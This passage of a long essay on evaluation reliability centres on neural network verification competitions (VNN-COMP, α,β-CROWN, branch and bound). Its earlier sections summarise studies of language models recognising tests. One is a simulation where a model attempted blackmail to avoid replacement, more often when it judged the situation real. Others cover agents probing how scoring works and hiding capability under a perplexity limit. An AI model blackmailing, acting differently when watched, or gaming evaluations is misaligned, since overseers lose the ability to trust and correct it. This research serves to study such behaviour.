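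Selective submission can distort even a test with a constant supply of new questions. In Chatbot Arena, visitors ask whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies tested many private versions of their models there and published the results of only some. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

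Luck alone makes this worthwhile. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each measured rating misses the true one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will then be about 20 points too high on average. The companies also received unequal amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. In an experiment, training on data from the site improved results on Arena-Hard, a related automatic test, by up to 112%. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models of its own in the ranking.)

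LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its policy on private testing was public and that every developer could test privately. It said that testing before release helps developers find out what people prefer, and that any advantage from picking a lucky version fades as new votes arrive. It also objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, so the 112% figure is weak evidence about human votes.

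The reply is convincing about luck, since new votes do correct a rating that was too high by chance. But they don't correct the rating of a version that pleases the site's voters and is no better elsewhere. In April 2025 Meta's entry, an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had optimised for conversation, ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena also changed its own rules. VNN-COMP's competition versions raise the same problem in a milder form, since their code is mostly public and their developers label them plainly.

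VNN-COMP avoids most selective submission by holding one final run a year. Brix and colleagues considered accepting tools continuously, which would give users a current ranking, but warned that teams could then tune their tools on the evaluation instances before submitting.

### Measuring whether a model can tell

In a verification competition, the developers adapt to the test, whereas a language model may adapt by itself if it picks up signs that it is being tested. The ability to pick up these signs is called evaluation awareness.

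Researchers usually measure whether a model can recognise a test by giving it a transcript and asking whether the conversation came from a test or from real use. They report the result as AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish evaluations from real use, using 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. For records in which a model worked as an agent, the best AUC was 0.95.

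Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with newer models, using 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. They had a pool of 20 questions, such as whether the user seemed to know already what a good response would look like. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the records and kept the one that best separated tests from real use. This form of elicitation closely resembles tuning a verifier for each network. A fixed set of questions had underestimated some models by up to 0.08.

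| Models | AUROC, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, three models | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI, three models | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google, oldest and newest | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | Between 0.78 and 0.81 |

Each company's newest model did best in its family. These figures cover all the records, including the 20% that the researchers used to choose the questions, so they may be slightly too high.

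Real conversations contain answers from many models, and a model under test can rank higher or lower depending on which models' conversations the researchers collected. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, all six models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. The identity of the model that wrote the answers accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, although it should have had no effect. Replacing the last few messages with text from the model under test didn't remove the problem.

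A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether certain coding and office tasks were meant to get practical work done or to measure performance, it almost never chose measurement. When they asked where the records of those tasks came from, it chose a benchmark at least 89% of the time. Both answers are reasonable, since a good benchmark contains tasks that somebody might want done.

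These experiments show what models can do when asked directly. A model that is busy with a task may not consider the question, or may consider it without writing anything down. The results also depend on the model answering honestly, which nobody has tested. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can examine that instead of asking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open-weight models using a linear probe, a simple formula trained to read information from that activity. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But information inside a model doesn't necessarily affect what the model does.

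How easily a model recognises a test also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute's near-chance result on ordinary coding tasks suggests that evaluators can make tests harder to recognise.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a model working in a company's email system learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test before it acted. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

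Suppose those two rates held generally, and let a be the share of test runs that the model recognises as a test. If r is the rate of misbehaviour when it takes the situation for real, and t the rate when it recognises a test, the evaluator will observe

*a × t + (1 − a) × r.*

If the model recognises half of the runs as tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour is about 31%. If it recognises 95% of them, the observed rate is about 9%, even though the model would still misbehave 55% of the time when it believed the situation was real. The error is a × (r − t), where a is the share of runs the model recognises as tests, r is its misbehaviour rate when it believes the situation is real, and t is its rate when it recognises a test. Recognition therefore does not bias the measurement if the model behaves the same way in both cases.

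The blackmail figures don't prove that recognition caused the difference. Runs in which the model called the situation real may have differed in other ways, and a model inclined towards blackmail might reason its way to treating the scenario as real. Experiments that change the model's beliefs are more informative. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to secretly break rules or withhold information, which cut such behaviour in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. They also showed that awareness of being tested reduced the behaviour and unawareness increased it, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests more often.

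In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested a possible remedy. They trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, only when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity to suppress that recognition, and the model wrote code as it would for real users, even when the prompt contained signs of a test. The behaviour was harmless, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the model to do it. An evaluator who applies the method to a new model doesn't know how that model would behave with real users, so it's harder to tell whether the method has worked. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

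Other evidence points to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. The findings are compatible if the effect depends on the situation. A model has little reason to solve an arithmetic problem differently in a test, whereas a staged opportunity for blackmail suggests which response the tester hopes to see. A model's statements can also be a poor guide to what it has recognised. According to Li and colleagues, models without a reasoning stage mention the possibility of a test in under 1% of cases, but this doesn't show that they are unaware of it.

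So evaluators can't apply one standard correction to every result. Li and colleagues recommend publishing an awareness score alongside each safety evaluation, which would warn readers about easily recognised tests. The score doesn't show how large the error is, because that also depends on how the model's behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests, the equivalent of an "unknown" result in VNN-COMP.

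Models may also look for information about the test. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents under evaluation had tried to learn how the scoring worked.

### Limiting progress by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a staged situation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in pieces called tokens. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i in a text of n tokens, its average loss is

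*L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),*

and its perplexity is eᴸ. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and better prediction in this first stage of training generally means a more capable model later.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that he acknowledges:

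- Different companies' figures are hard to compare.
- A perplexity figure doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability.
- It misses progress made outside the first stage of training.
- Nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit, partly because it is easy to game. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could put more effort into that stage instead of improving its model's predictions.

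Larsen and colleagues also point out that a company could game a perplexity limit by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test text contain a Z, and the model gives each a probability of one in a billion. Each adds 20.7 to the total loss, so the average loss rises by about 0.2 and perplexity rises from 4 to almost 5. The model would look considerably weaker but be nearly as useful. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and less open to gaming than a promise to write a convincing safety case, though they prefer other ways of slowing progress.

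Using fresh instances, as VNN-COMP does, would not help here. New instances reveal when a team has made its tool look better than it is, but a company facing a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse. A model that avoids Z does badly on any new English text. An evaluator would have to look for the hidden ability, for example by training the model briefly on ordinary text and measuring again, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their password-locked models.

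## How the competitions changed verification methods

Every team in the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, ran its verifier on ordinary processors (CPUs). In 2022, the top three teams all chose machines with a graphics processor (GPU) and relied on a strategy called branch and bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN has won every year since the organisers introduced a ranking in 2021. Several rival tools now use its techniques, and its developers have also used them in ARCH-COMP.

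### Splitting until the bounds are tight enough

Branch and bound alternates between two steps. In the bounding step, the verifier computes limits on the network's output over all permitted inputs. If the limits are too wide to prove the property, the verifier branches: it splits the problem into pieces and computes new limits for each.

A toy example is the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1, and the property y ≤ 1.5. The crudest kind of bound propagation, which records only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network, gives y ≤ 2. This bound is too weak to prove the property because it allows both terms to reach 1 at once, even though one is large only when the other is small.

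Splitting the range at x = 0.5 gives two pieces:

- For x between 0 and 0.5, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1.
- For x between 0.5 and 1, the first term is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5.

In both pieces y ≤ 1.5. The pieces cover the whole range, so this is a proof.

A stricter property needs more pieces. If the verifier cuts the range into k equal parts, then on the part from a to a + 1/k the first term is at most a + 1/k and the second at most 1 − a. The limit is therefore

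*y ≤ 1 + 1/k.*

Proving y ≤ 1.1 takes ten pieces, and proving y ≤ 1.001 takes a thousand. The bound y ≤ 1 is also true, but splitting can't prove it with any number of pieces. This network has only one input. Each additional input multiplies the number of pieces, so a verifier that relies on splitting alone soon runs out of time.

### What α,β-CROWN adds

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. CROWN (2018) bounds each quantity with a linear function of the inputs instead of a fixed number, so it tracks how quantities depend on each other. On the toy network, both neurons are stable, so CROWN's bounds are exact and it proves y ≤ 1 without any splits.

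The problem becomes harder if x can lie anywhere between −2 and 1.5, because either ReLU can then switch between its two cases. A straight line can't follow the bend, so CROWN uses one line above the curve and another below it. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

*ReLU(x) ≤ (3/7)(x + 2) and ReLU(1 − x) ≤ (6/7)(1.5 − x).*

The sum of these lines is 15/7 − 3x/7, which is largest at x = −2, where it equals 3. The network outputs 3 there, so the limit is exact. The crude method would have given a limit of 1.5 + 3 = 4.5.

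Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower line, because it never rises above the ReLU curve. CROWN sets the slope to 0 if more of the argument's range is negative and to 1 if more of it is positive. Here that gives 0 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second, so the bound is y ≥ 1 − x, which can be as low as −0.5. That is useless, since a sum of two ReLUs is never negative. A slope of 1 for both gives y ≥ x + (1 − x) = 1, the true minimum. α-CROWN, the source of the α in the tool's name, treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them step by step, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

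The β deals with a side effect of splitting neurons, which is what verifiers usually do in large networks. Suppose a network has two inputs between −1 and 1, and the verifier is working on the case where a neuron's argument, x₁ + x₂, is at least 0. Say that its upper line for the output is −x₁ − x₂. Over the whole square of inputs this line reaches 2, but only at a corner that the case excludes. β-CROWN adds a multiple of the split condition to the line:

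*−x₁ − x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂), with β at least 0.*

Wherever x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, the added term never lowers the line, so the highest value of the new expression over the whole square is still a valid limit. With β = 1, the expression is 0 everywhere, and the limit falls from 2 to 0, which is exact. The tool searches for good values of β the same way it searches for good slopes.

Earlier tools gave such conditions to a linear-programming solver, a general program for optimising under linear constraints. These solvers are precise but hard to run on a GPU. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced most of that work with bound propagation. They kept the solver for as few cases as possible because, they noted, bound propagation alone could miss contradictions between the splits and would therefore be incomplete. On a single GPU, their method was about ten times as fast as existing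 methods based on linear programming. The calculation is the same for every piece, so a GPU can process many pieces at once.

Verifiers next added cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that the real network satisfies for every permitted input but that solutions to the verifier's simplified version might violate. Suppose p₁ is 1 when one neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and p₂ does the same for another neuron. To make the problem easier, solvers let these variables take any value from 0 to 1. If no permitted input turns on both neurons, then p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 is always true, but the simplified problem may have a solution with p₁ = p₂ = 0.8. Adding the inequality rules out that solution. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* describes how to include any such inequality in bound propagation while keeping the speed of a GPU.

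In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added a method that discards parts of a piece once they are known to contain no counterexample. The team reports in Kaulen and colleagues that this cut the total running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a control system. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the whole problem to a conventional solver, along with the bounds it has computed.

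SuperSimple, the 2026 baseline, optimises the slopes but never splits, so its results give a rough idea of how much the later additions matter. It proved about a quarter as many properties as α,β-CROWN, though some of that gap comes from its weaker hardware.

### Who won, and on what hardware

α,β-CROWN also won in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the top places for the other ranked years, with the kind of machine each team chose.

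| Year | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN (GPU) | VeriNet (CPU) | ERAN and OVAL (both GPU) |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN (GPU) | MN-BaB (GPU) | VeriNet (GPU) |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN (GPU) | NeuralSAT (GPU) | PyRAT (CPU) |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN (GPU) | Vibecheck (GPU) | PyRAT (GPU) |

The move to GPUs was less complete than the 2022 result suggests. PyRAT came third in 2025 on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. It came third again the next year, when its developers chose a GPU machine. VeriNet, from Imperial College London, switched to a GPU machine between 2021 and 2022 and finished one place lower.

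Branch and bound spread at about the same time. Brix and colleagues report that the top two tools used it in 2021 and the top three in 2022. MN-BaB, the 2022 runner-up, combined it with a technique that bounds several neurons jointly instead of one at a time. ERAN had brought that technique to the competition in 2021. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues again described the best tools as using GPU-based bound propagation within branch and bound.

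### Whether the competition caused the change

The central ideas are older than the ranking. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel et al., 2020) showed that splitting ReLUs could handle image networks on which earlier methods often failed, and Bunel had published a first version in 2018. Xu and colleagues combined bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU in November 2020, eight months before α,β-CROWN's first win.

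The researchers were also already active before the first competition. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) lists 18 groups that had planned, before the pandemic, to enter it. They include a branch-and-bound team from Oxford and DeepMind and the developers of auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN runs on. Only eight teams took part, including Oxford's OVAL but not auto_LiRPA. The 2020 results therefore understate what researchers could already do, and part of the apparent leap from 2020 to 2021 came from a strong group entering a year late.

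The rules did favour GPU tools once they arrived, though. Teams could choose a GPU machine at no extra cost, and the organisers run one instance at a time. A GPU tool can use the whole GPU on one instance, while a CPU tool that uses a single core leaves most of the machine idle. Outside VNN-COMP, an engineer with a long list of properties could run such a CPU tool on dozens of instances at once. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, König (2025) raises this as a general problem in comparing CPU and GPU tools.

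Each instance also has its own time limit. A tool can't use time saved on a hopeless instance for the next one, so the best policy is always to keep splitting until the limit. Brix and colleagues suggested setting one limit for a whole benchmark instead, which would reward tools that detect hopeless cases early. They also suggested giving tools many properties of the same network at once, so that a tool could reuse parts of one proof in the next. Somewhat different tools might have done well under those rules. The organisers still list such a batch mode as an idea for the future.

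Some entrants describe changes that followed from the competition or from its winner. Stony Brook University's nnenum uses a different basic method, but its developers wrote in 2025 that they had added bounds similar to CROWN's over the past few years. Bright, new in 2026, implements α-CROWN and β-CROWN directly. PyRAT's developers extended their tool "for this year competition" to read properties that involve several networks, which the new version of VNN-LIB had made possible.

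This suggests that the competition mostly recorded the invention and then sped up its adoption. A team that had lost to α,β-CROWN on the same instances, at the same price, could not blame its own choice of test problems, and the winner's code was public. It's impossible to say how much the competition sped up adoption, because GPUs were taking over machine learning anyway and there is no version of the field without a competition to compare against.

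### Tools that solve different instances

König tested whether one method is best, as a ranking with the same winner every year suggests. The study, run outside the competition, compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the research literature, using 100 images for each classifier. Each run had a one-hour limit, and the study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. All the tools ran with their default settings, as a new user would run them.

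The study counts how many instances each tool solved, but also how much it added to the others. If s(V) is the number of instances that at least one tool in the set V solves, then the marginal contribution of tool v is

*s(V) − s(V without v),*

the number of instances that only v can solve. This measure has an obvious flaw. If tools A and B solve the same 100 instances and tool C solves ten others, A and B both get zero, although anyone assembling a set of tools would want one of them. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, corrects for this. It imagines the tools joining the set one after another, counts how many new instances each one adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order. A comes before B half of the time, so A and B get 50 each and C gets ten.

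The table shows König's results for the three GPU tools on ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances for each kind of image. BaDNB is part of OVAL, and the version of α,β-CROWN tested dates from around 2022.

| | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | BaDNB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: solved | 2,247 | 2,103 | 1,188 |
| Handwritten digits: solved by this tool only | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Handwritten digits: Shapley value | 966 | 903 | 440 |
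| Colour photographs: solved | 1,828 | 1,639 | 2,332 |
| Colour photographs: solved by this tool only | 7 | 20 | 250 |
| Colour photographs: Shapley value | 693 | 604 | 1,066 |

On the digits, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, but none that the other two verifiers both missed. On the photographs, BaDNB solved 504 more instances than α,β-CROWN. BaDNB had shared third place in 2021 as part of OVAL but didn't enter in 2022, so the 2022 ranking gives no evidence of how well it performs.

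The ranking of the tools also changed with the type of problem. Among the CPU tools, Marabou was well behind most others when the permitted changes to a digit image were tiny, but it was competitive or better when they were larger. König found similar differences in the 2022 competition results. On fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN solved similar numbers of instances, but often different ones.

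This is good evidence that no single tool is best, but weaker evidence about the methods behind the tools. α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB stopped with errors on many of the photograph instances, most of them unexplained, and a tool may crash even though its method is good. Settings chosen by an expert could also have changed the order of the tools. The practical gain from combining tools was small. All three together solved 2,308 digit instances, 61 more than α,β-CROWN alone, and 2,364 photograph instances, 32 more than BaDNB alone. A user who picked the right tool for each kind of network would therefore lose very little by running just that one. But a user who relied on VNN-COMP's overall ranking would have picked α,β-CROWN for both kinds.

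Measuring marginal contribution could be useful in red-teaming too. Suppose ten automated attack methods all find the same 200 jailbreaks, and an eleventh finds only five, none of them among the 200. A ranking by total jailbreaks found would put the eleventh method last, even though it is the only one whose removal would cause an evaluator to miss any jailbreaks.

### What convergence costs

Three of the nineteen tools that took part in at least one of the first three competitions were still competing in 2026: α,β-CROWN, nnenum and NNV. VeriNet, ERAN, OVAL and MN-BaB, which together took all the second and third places in 2021 and 2022, had stopped competing by then. The reports don't record why teams left. Losing to the same tool each year may have discouraged some, but research tools also disappear because doctoral students graduate and grants end.

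New tools have replaced earlier ones, and six of the 13 tools in 2026 had not competed the year before. The full field still uses a wider range of methods than the top-ranked tools do. CORA and PyRAT represent sets of values with zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which are more flexible and can capture a ReLU network's behavior exactly, but require more computation. NeuralSAT adapts a technique from SAT solving. When it finds that a combination of neuron states can't occur, it identifies which states conflict and avoids that conflict in the rest of the search.

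The alternatives have done less well, however. nnenum, which uses star sets and runs on CPUs, came fourth of 11 in 2022, sixth of seven in 2025 and eleventh of 13 in 2026. Its developers entered it in only about half of the regular benchmarks, so its rankings reflect the benchmarks it skipped as well as its method.

Shared code is a bigger worry than agreement on a method that works. The bug in auto_LiRPA produced the same false proofs in both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Two tools with the same strategy but separate code would probably not have made the same mistake, and a third tool with a different strategy would have been an even better check. But the ranking gives nobody a reason to maintain such a tool if it comes eleventh.

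### From single networks to control loops

Linear bounds are even more useful when a network steers a machine, because errors accumulate from one decision to the next. Suppose a controller reads a position x between −1 and 1 and outputs a correction u, which is always within 0.01 of −0.5x, and the next position is x + u. A verifier that keeps only the highest and lowest values bounds u between −0.51 and 0.51, and therefore the next position between −1.51 and 1.51. After another step the limit is about 2.28, so the machine appears to be moving away from the centre. With the linear bound, the next position is 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.01. The limit is then 0.51 after one step and about 0.27 after two, which shows that the controller is bringing the machine back towards the centre.

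Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois, which also leads the work on α,β-CROWN, entered CROWN-Reach in AINNCS in 2024. CROWN-Reach uses CROWN to compute linear bounds on the controller's output and Flow*, an older ARCH-COMP tool, to calculate how the physical system moves between decisions.

Tracking dependencies was not new to AINNCS. CORA and JuliaReach already did it, because closed-loop tools need it. CROWN-Reach added a fast, well-tested way to bound the network itself. AINNCS has no ranking, so the hope of winning can't have motivated the transfer. The simplest explanation is that the same researchers were interested in both problems. Methods have also moved in the other direction. CORA, which began as a tool for continuous and hybrid systems, came sixth in VNN-COMP in 2026.

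### A verifier written by an AI

A coding agent wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 2,278.6 points and solved 3,108 instances, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344.0 and solved 3,164. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for Vibecheck and one for α,β-CROWN.

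Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum that year. That tool had competed since 2020, and it solved 1,378 instances.

Vibecheck combines most of the field's known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, a conventional solver and α-CROWN-style slope optimisation. Its developers describe the GPU-based branch-and-bound part as "maybe new". So the result mainly shows that an AI model, directed by experts, can turn a decade of published research into a tool that nearly matches the best one. Bak is an expert who has entered tools in VNN-COMP since its first year, and the competition's website lists him as one of its two general chairs. Someone without that background might not have known what to ask for, or noticed when the agent went wrong.

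How much the shared tests contributed to the success has to be inferred, because the developers' description in Ladner and colleagues covers their techniques but not how they used the benchmarks. But the competition provides almost everything a coding agent needs to correct its own work. It has thousands of instances in a standard format, each with a time limit, and the answers and running times of earlier tools on the older benchmarks are online. A program can quickly check a claimed counterexample. An agent can therefore change the code, run it, see which instances it newly solves or no longer solves, and try again without waiting for a person. If every paper in the field had used its own benchmarks, Wehbe and Bak would have had to build all this first.

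The tests help only developers who run them. Agate's developer had access to the same instances but still missed the bug that lost the tool all its points.

The clean record is also less reassuring for Vibecheck's proofs than for its counterexamples. Of its 3,108 answers, 1,947 were proofs. An agent working towards a score could unintentionally produce a false proof that no test exposes. But Vibecheck gave no proof on any instance where a rival found a valid counterexample, and the 2026 benchmarks included SoundnessBench, which is designed to catch false proofs. If Vibecheck's code is separate from auto_LiRPA, its agreement with α,β-CROWN is stronger evidence than agreement between two tools that share the library.

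Vibecheck took part in every benchmark, which may matter more for the competition than its rank. The work of supporting so many kinds of network can hold back new teams and specialised tools. An agent that can do most of that work in two months would let a small team with one good idea enter every benchmark. But the same agent makes it just as easy to build another tool from the methods that already win.

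## How results are reported and progress is measured

Ladner and colleagues list the code address and commit (an identifier for one exact version of the source) for nearly every entrant, including Vibecheck, which came second. They also list the machine used and any licences needed. Readers can use these records to rerun the tools and test claims of progress, including some that the competition's own headline figures seem to support.

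### What a competition report contains

The 2026 report starts with the rules, then prints each team's description of its tool and each proposer's description of its benchmark. For every benchmark, a table shows how many proofs, counterexamples and wrong answers each tool gave. Another table, many pages long, lists running times for each instance and marks each penalty with a red cross. The result files and scoring scripts are online.

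The competition reports include most bad results, but the organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's table if it timed out on every instance. The reports include Agate's −97,530 points on safeNLP and its developer's account of the bug that caused them. In 2024 the organisers marked 281 of NeuralSAT's answers as wrong, which left it with zero points in the regular track. They later found that they had penalised correct answers for being in an unexpected format. They kept the official table, added a note above it, and put updated results in an appendix.

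Review by the entrants is a good way to catch mistakes that lower a team's score, but a team has less reason to point out a mistake that raises its own score.

The organisers also write about the competition's own faults, such as rules that didn't specify what to do when a tool misreported a network's output. But some of this text has become boilerplate. The 2026 report's paragraph on that year's improvements repeats the 2025 one almost word for word, including the statement that the organisers had introduced papers about the tools. Kaulen and colleagues describe how those papers were introduced in 2025, when four of the seven tools had one in the host symposium's proceedings, reviewed by a committee drawn from the tool teams. A paper lets a team explain its method, and publication rewards work that might go unrewarded if the tool ranks low. But the reviewers were also competitors, and they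 judged short descriptions rather than auditing code.

ARCH-COMP presents its results more cautiously than VNN-COMP, both in its statutes and in the AINNCS organisers' warning about their choice of benchmarks. VNN-COMP's reports contain some similar warnings, but a reader who looks only at the ranking will miss them.

### What the largest network shows

The most quotable measure of progress in neural network verification is the size of the largest network in each competition. For the first three competitions, Brix and colleagues list 855,600 parameters in 2020, about 42 million in 2021 and 138 million in 2022, a 162-fold increase in two years. The largest network in 2026 was still the one from 2022, so by this measure there has been no progress since.

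Both readings are misleading. Most parameters in the 42-million-parameter network were zero. The 138-million-parameter network, VGGNet16, is a real image classifier, but its presence in the competition shows only that somebody proposed it. It accounts for 18 of the 3,373 regular instances in 2026.

More importantly, the properties range from letting a single pixel change to letting all 150,528 input values change. VGG-16's first layer applies 64 three-by-three filters across the image and produces about 3.2 million values. A single pixel can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of them. The others stay fixed, so the verifier can simply compute them. The effect spreads in later layers, but the verifier still has far less uncertainty to deal with than the parameter count suggests.

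The 2026 results show how poorly size predicts difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

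α,β-CROWN had the most trouble with ViT, whose networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Part of the reason is that ViT's proposers had removed the easy images, but its networks also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. A fairer statement of what verifiers can do would name the size of the network, how many inputs may vary and by how much, and the share of instances solved. It would also be much harder to put in a headline.

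### Scores from different years

The winner's score has tripled since 2021, which means nothing either:

| Year | Scored benchmarks (regular track from 2024) | α,β-CROWN's score | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 779.7 | 97.5% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1,200.0 | 100% |
| 2025 | 16 | 1,566.9 | 97.9% |
| 2026 | 24 | 2,344.0 | 97.7% |

The score rose because there were more benchmarks. Dividing by the maximum doesn't help, because the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points no matter how many instances it solves. If every tool solved twice as many instances of the same benchmarks next year, the scores would stay the same. The last column therefore shows only that α,β-CROWN was usually at or near the top.

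Counting solved instances avoids the rescaling, but the instances still change between years. Collins RUL, the aircraft-maintenance benchmark, had 62 instances in both 2025 and 2026, and several tools solved all of them each time. They found 23 violations in 2025 and 17 in 2026, so at least six instances must have changed. The instances are redrawn deliberately, which makes tuning harder but also makes results harder to compare over time.

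The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same commit for NeuralSAT, which provides an accidental control. If both entries are right, its code did not change, so any change in its results came from something else.

| Benchmark | Instances | NeuralSAT, 2025 | NeuralSAT, 2026 | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 112 | 137 | 129 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 153 | 136 | 175 | 177 |
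| ViT | 200 | 67 | 63 | 125 | 123 |
| YOLO | 72 | 52 | 64 | 61 | 66 |

α,β-CROWN's 31 additional solutions on CIFAR-100 look like a large improvement until one sees that NeuralSAT gained 25. Most of the increase may have come from easier images. On TinyImageNet, NeuralSAT lost 17 solutions while α,β-CROWN gained two, so there α,β-CROWN may have improved by more than its own numbers suggest.

The reported commit doesn't guarantee that the control tool stayed the same. Somebody may have copied the 2025 entry into the 2026 report without updating it, as happened with other text, and settings or supporting software could have changed even if the code didn't. Still, an unchanged tool would be a useful addition to every competition. The organisers could rerun the previous year's winner on the new instances, since its code is public, and report how many more the new version solves.

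### Six years of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, is the best one for comparing results over many years because its networks and properties are fixed. The table shows how many of the 186 instances each tool solved. The 2025 figures use the scoring that allowed a small tolerance.

| Tool | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 185 | 186 | 186 |
| nnenum | 185 | 186 | 183 |
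| PyRAT | Did not enter | 185 | 186 |
| CORA | Did not enter | 183 | 184 |
| NNV | 29 | 110 | 177 |

The best tools had almost no room left to improve on ACAS Xu by 2021, so the benchmark can't show whether they have improved since. It does show that NNV, which was weaker, has caught up, going from 29 solved instances to 177, although it also ran on different hardware in 2026.

Running times give more information about the leading tools. Instance 73 tests the second property on one of the 45 networks, and the organisers printed its 2021 results as an example. That year nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 64.8. In 2026 α,β-CROWN needed 3.9 seconds and nnenum 67.9. Tracking only α,β-CROWN would therefore show a 17-fold speed-up and tracking only nnenum a tenfold slowdown, while the fastest time on the instance fell by only 40%.

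One instance is weak evidence, and the machines changed between the two years, but the reversal is still a good reason to ask which tool a claim of progress refers to. In 2021 the organisers reported significant progress in speed and scale on ACAS Xu and the older CIFAR benchmark, but said they couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better hardware.

### The benchmark that nobody has chosen

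As a remedy, Brix and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the organisers choose one difficult, representative benchmark each year and keep it as a scored benchmark in later competitions. Keeping every old benchmark would be too much work for the entrants, and running old tools on new benchmarks would be unfair because teams tune each year's tools for that year's benchmarks.

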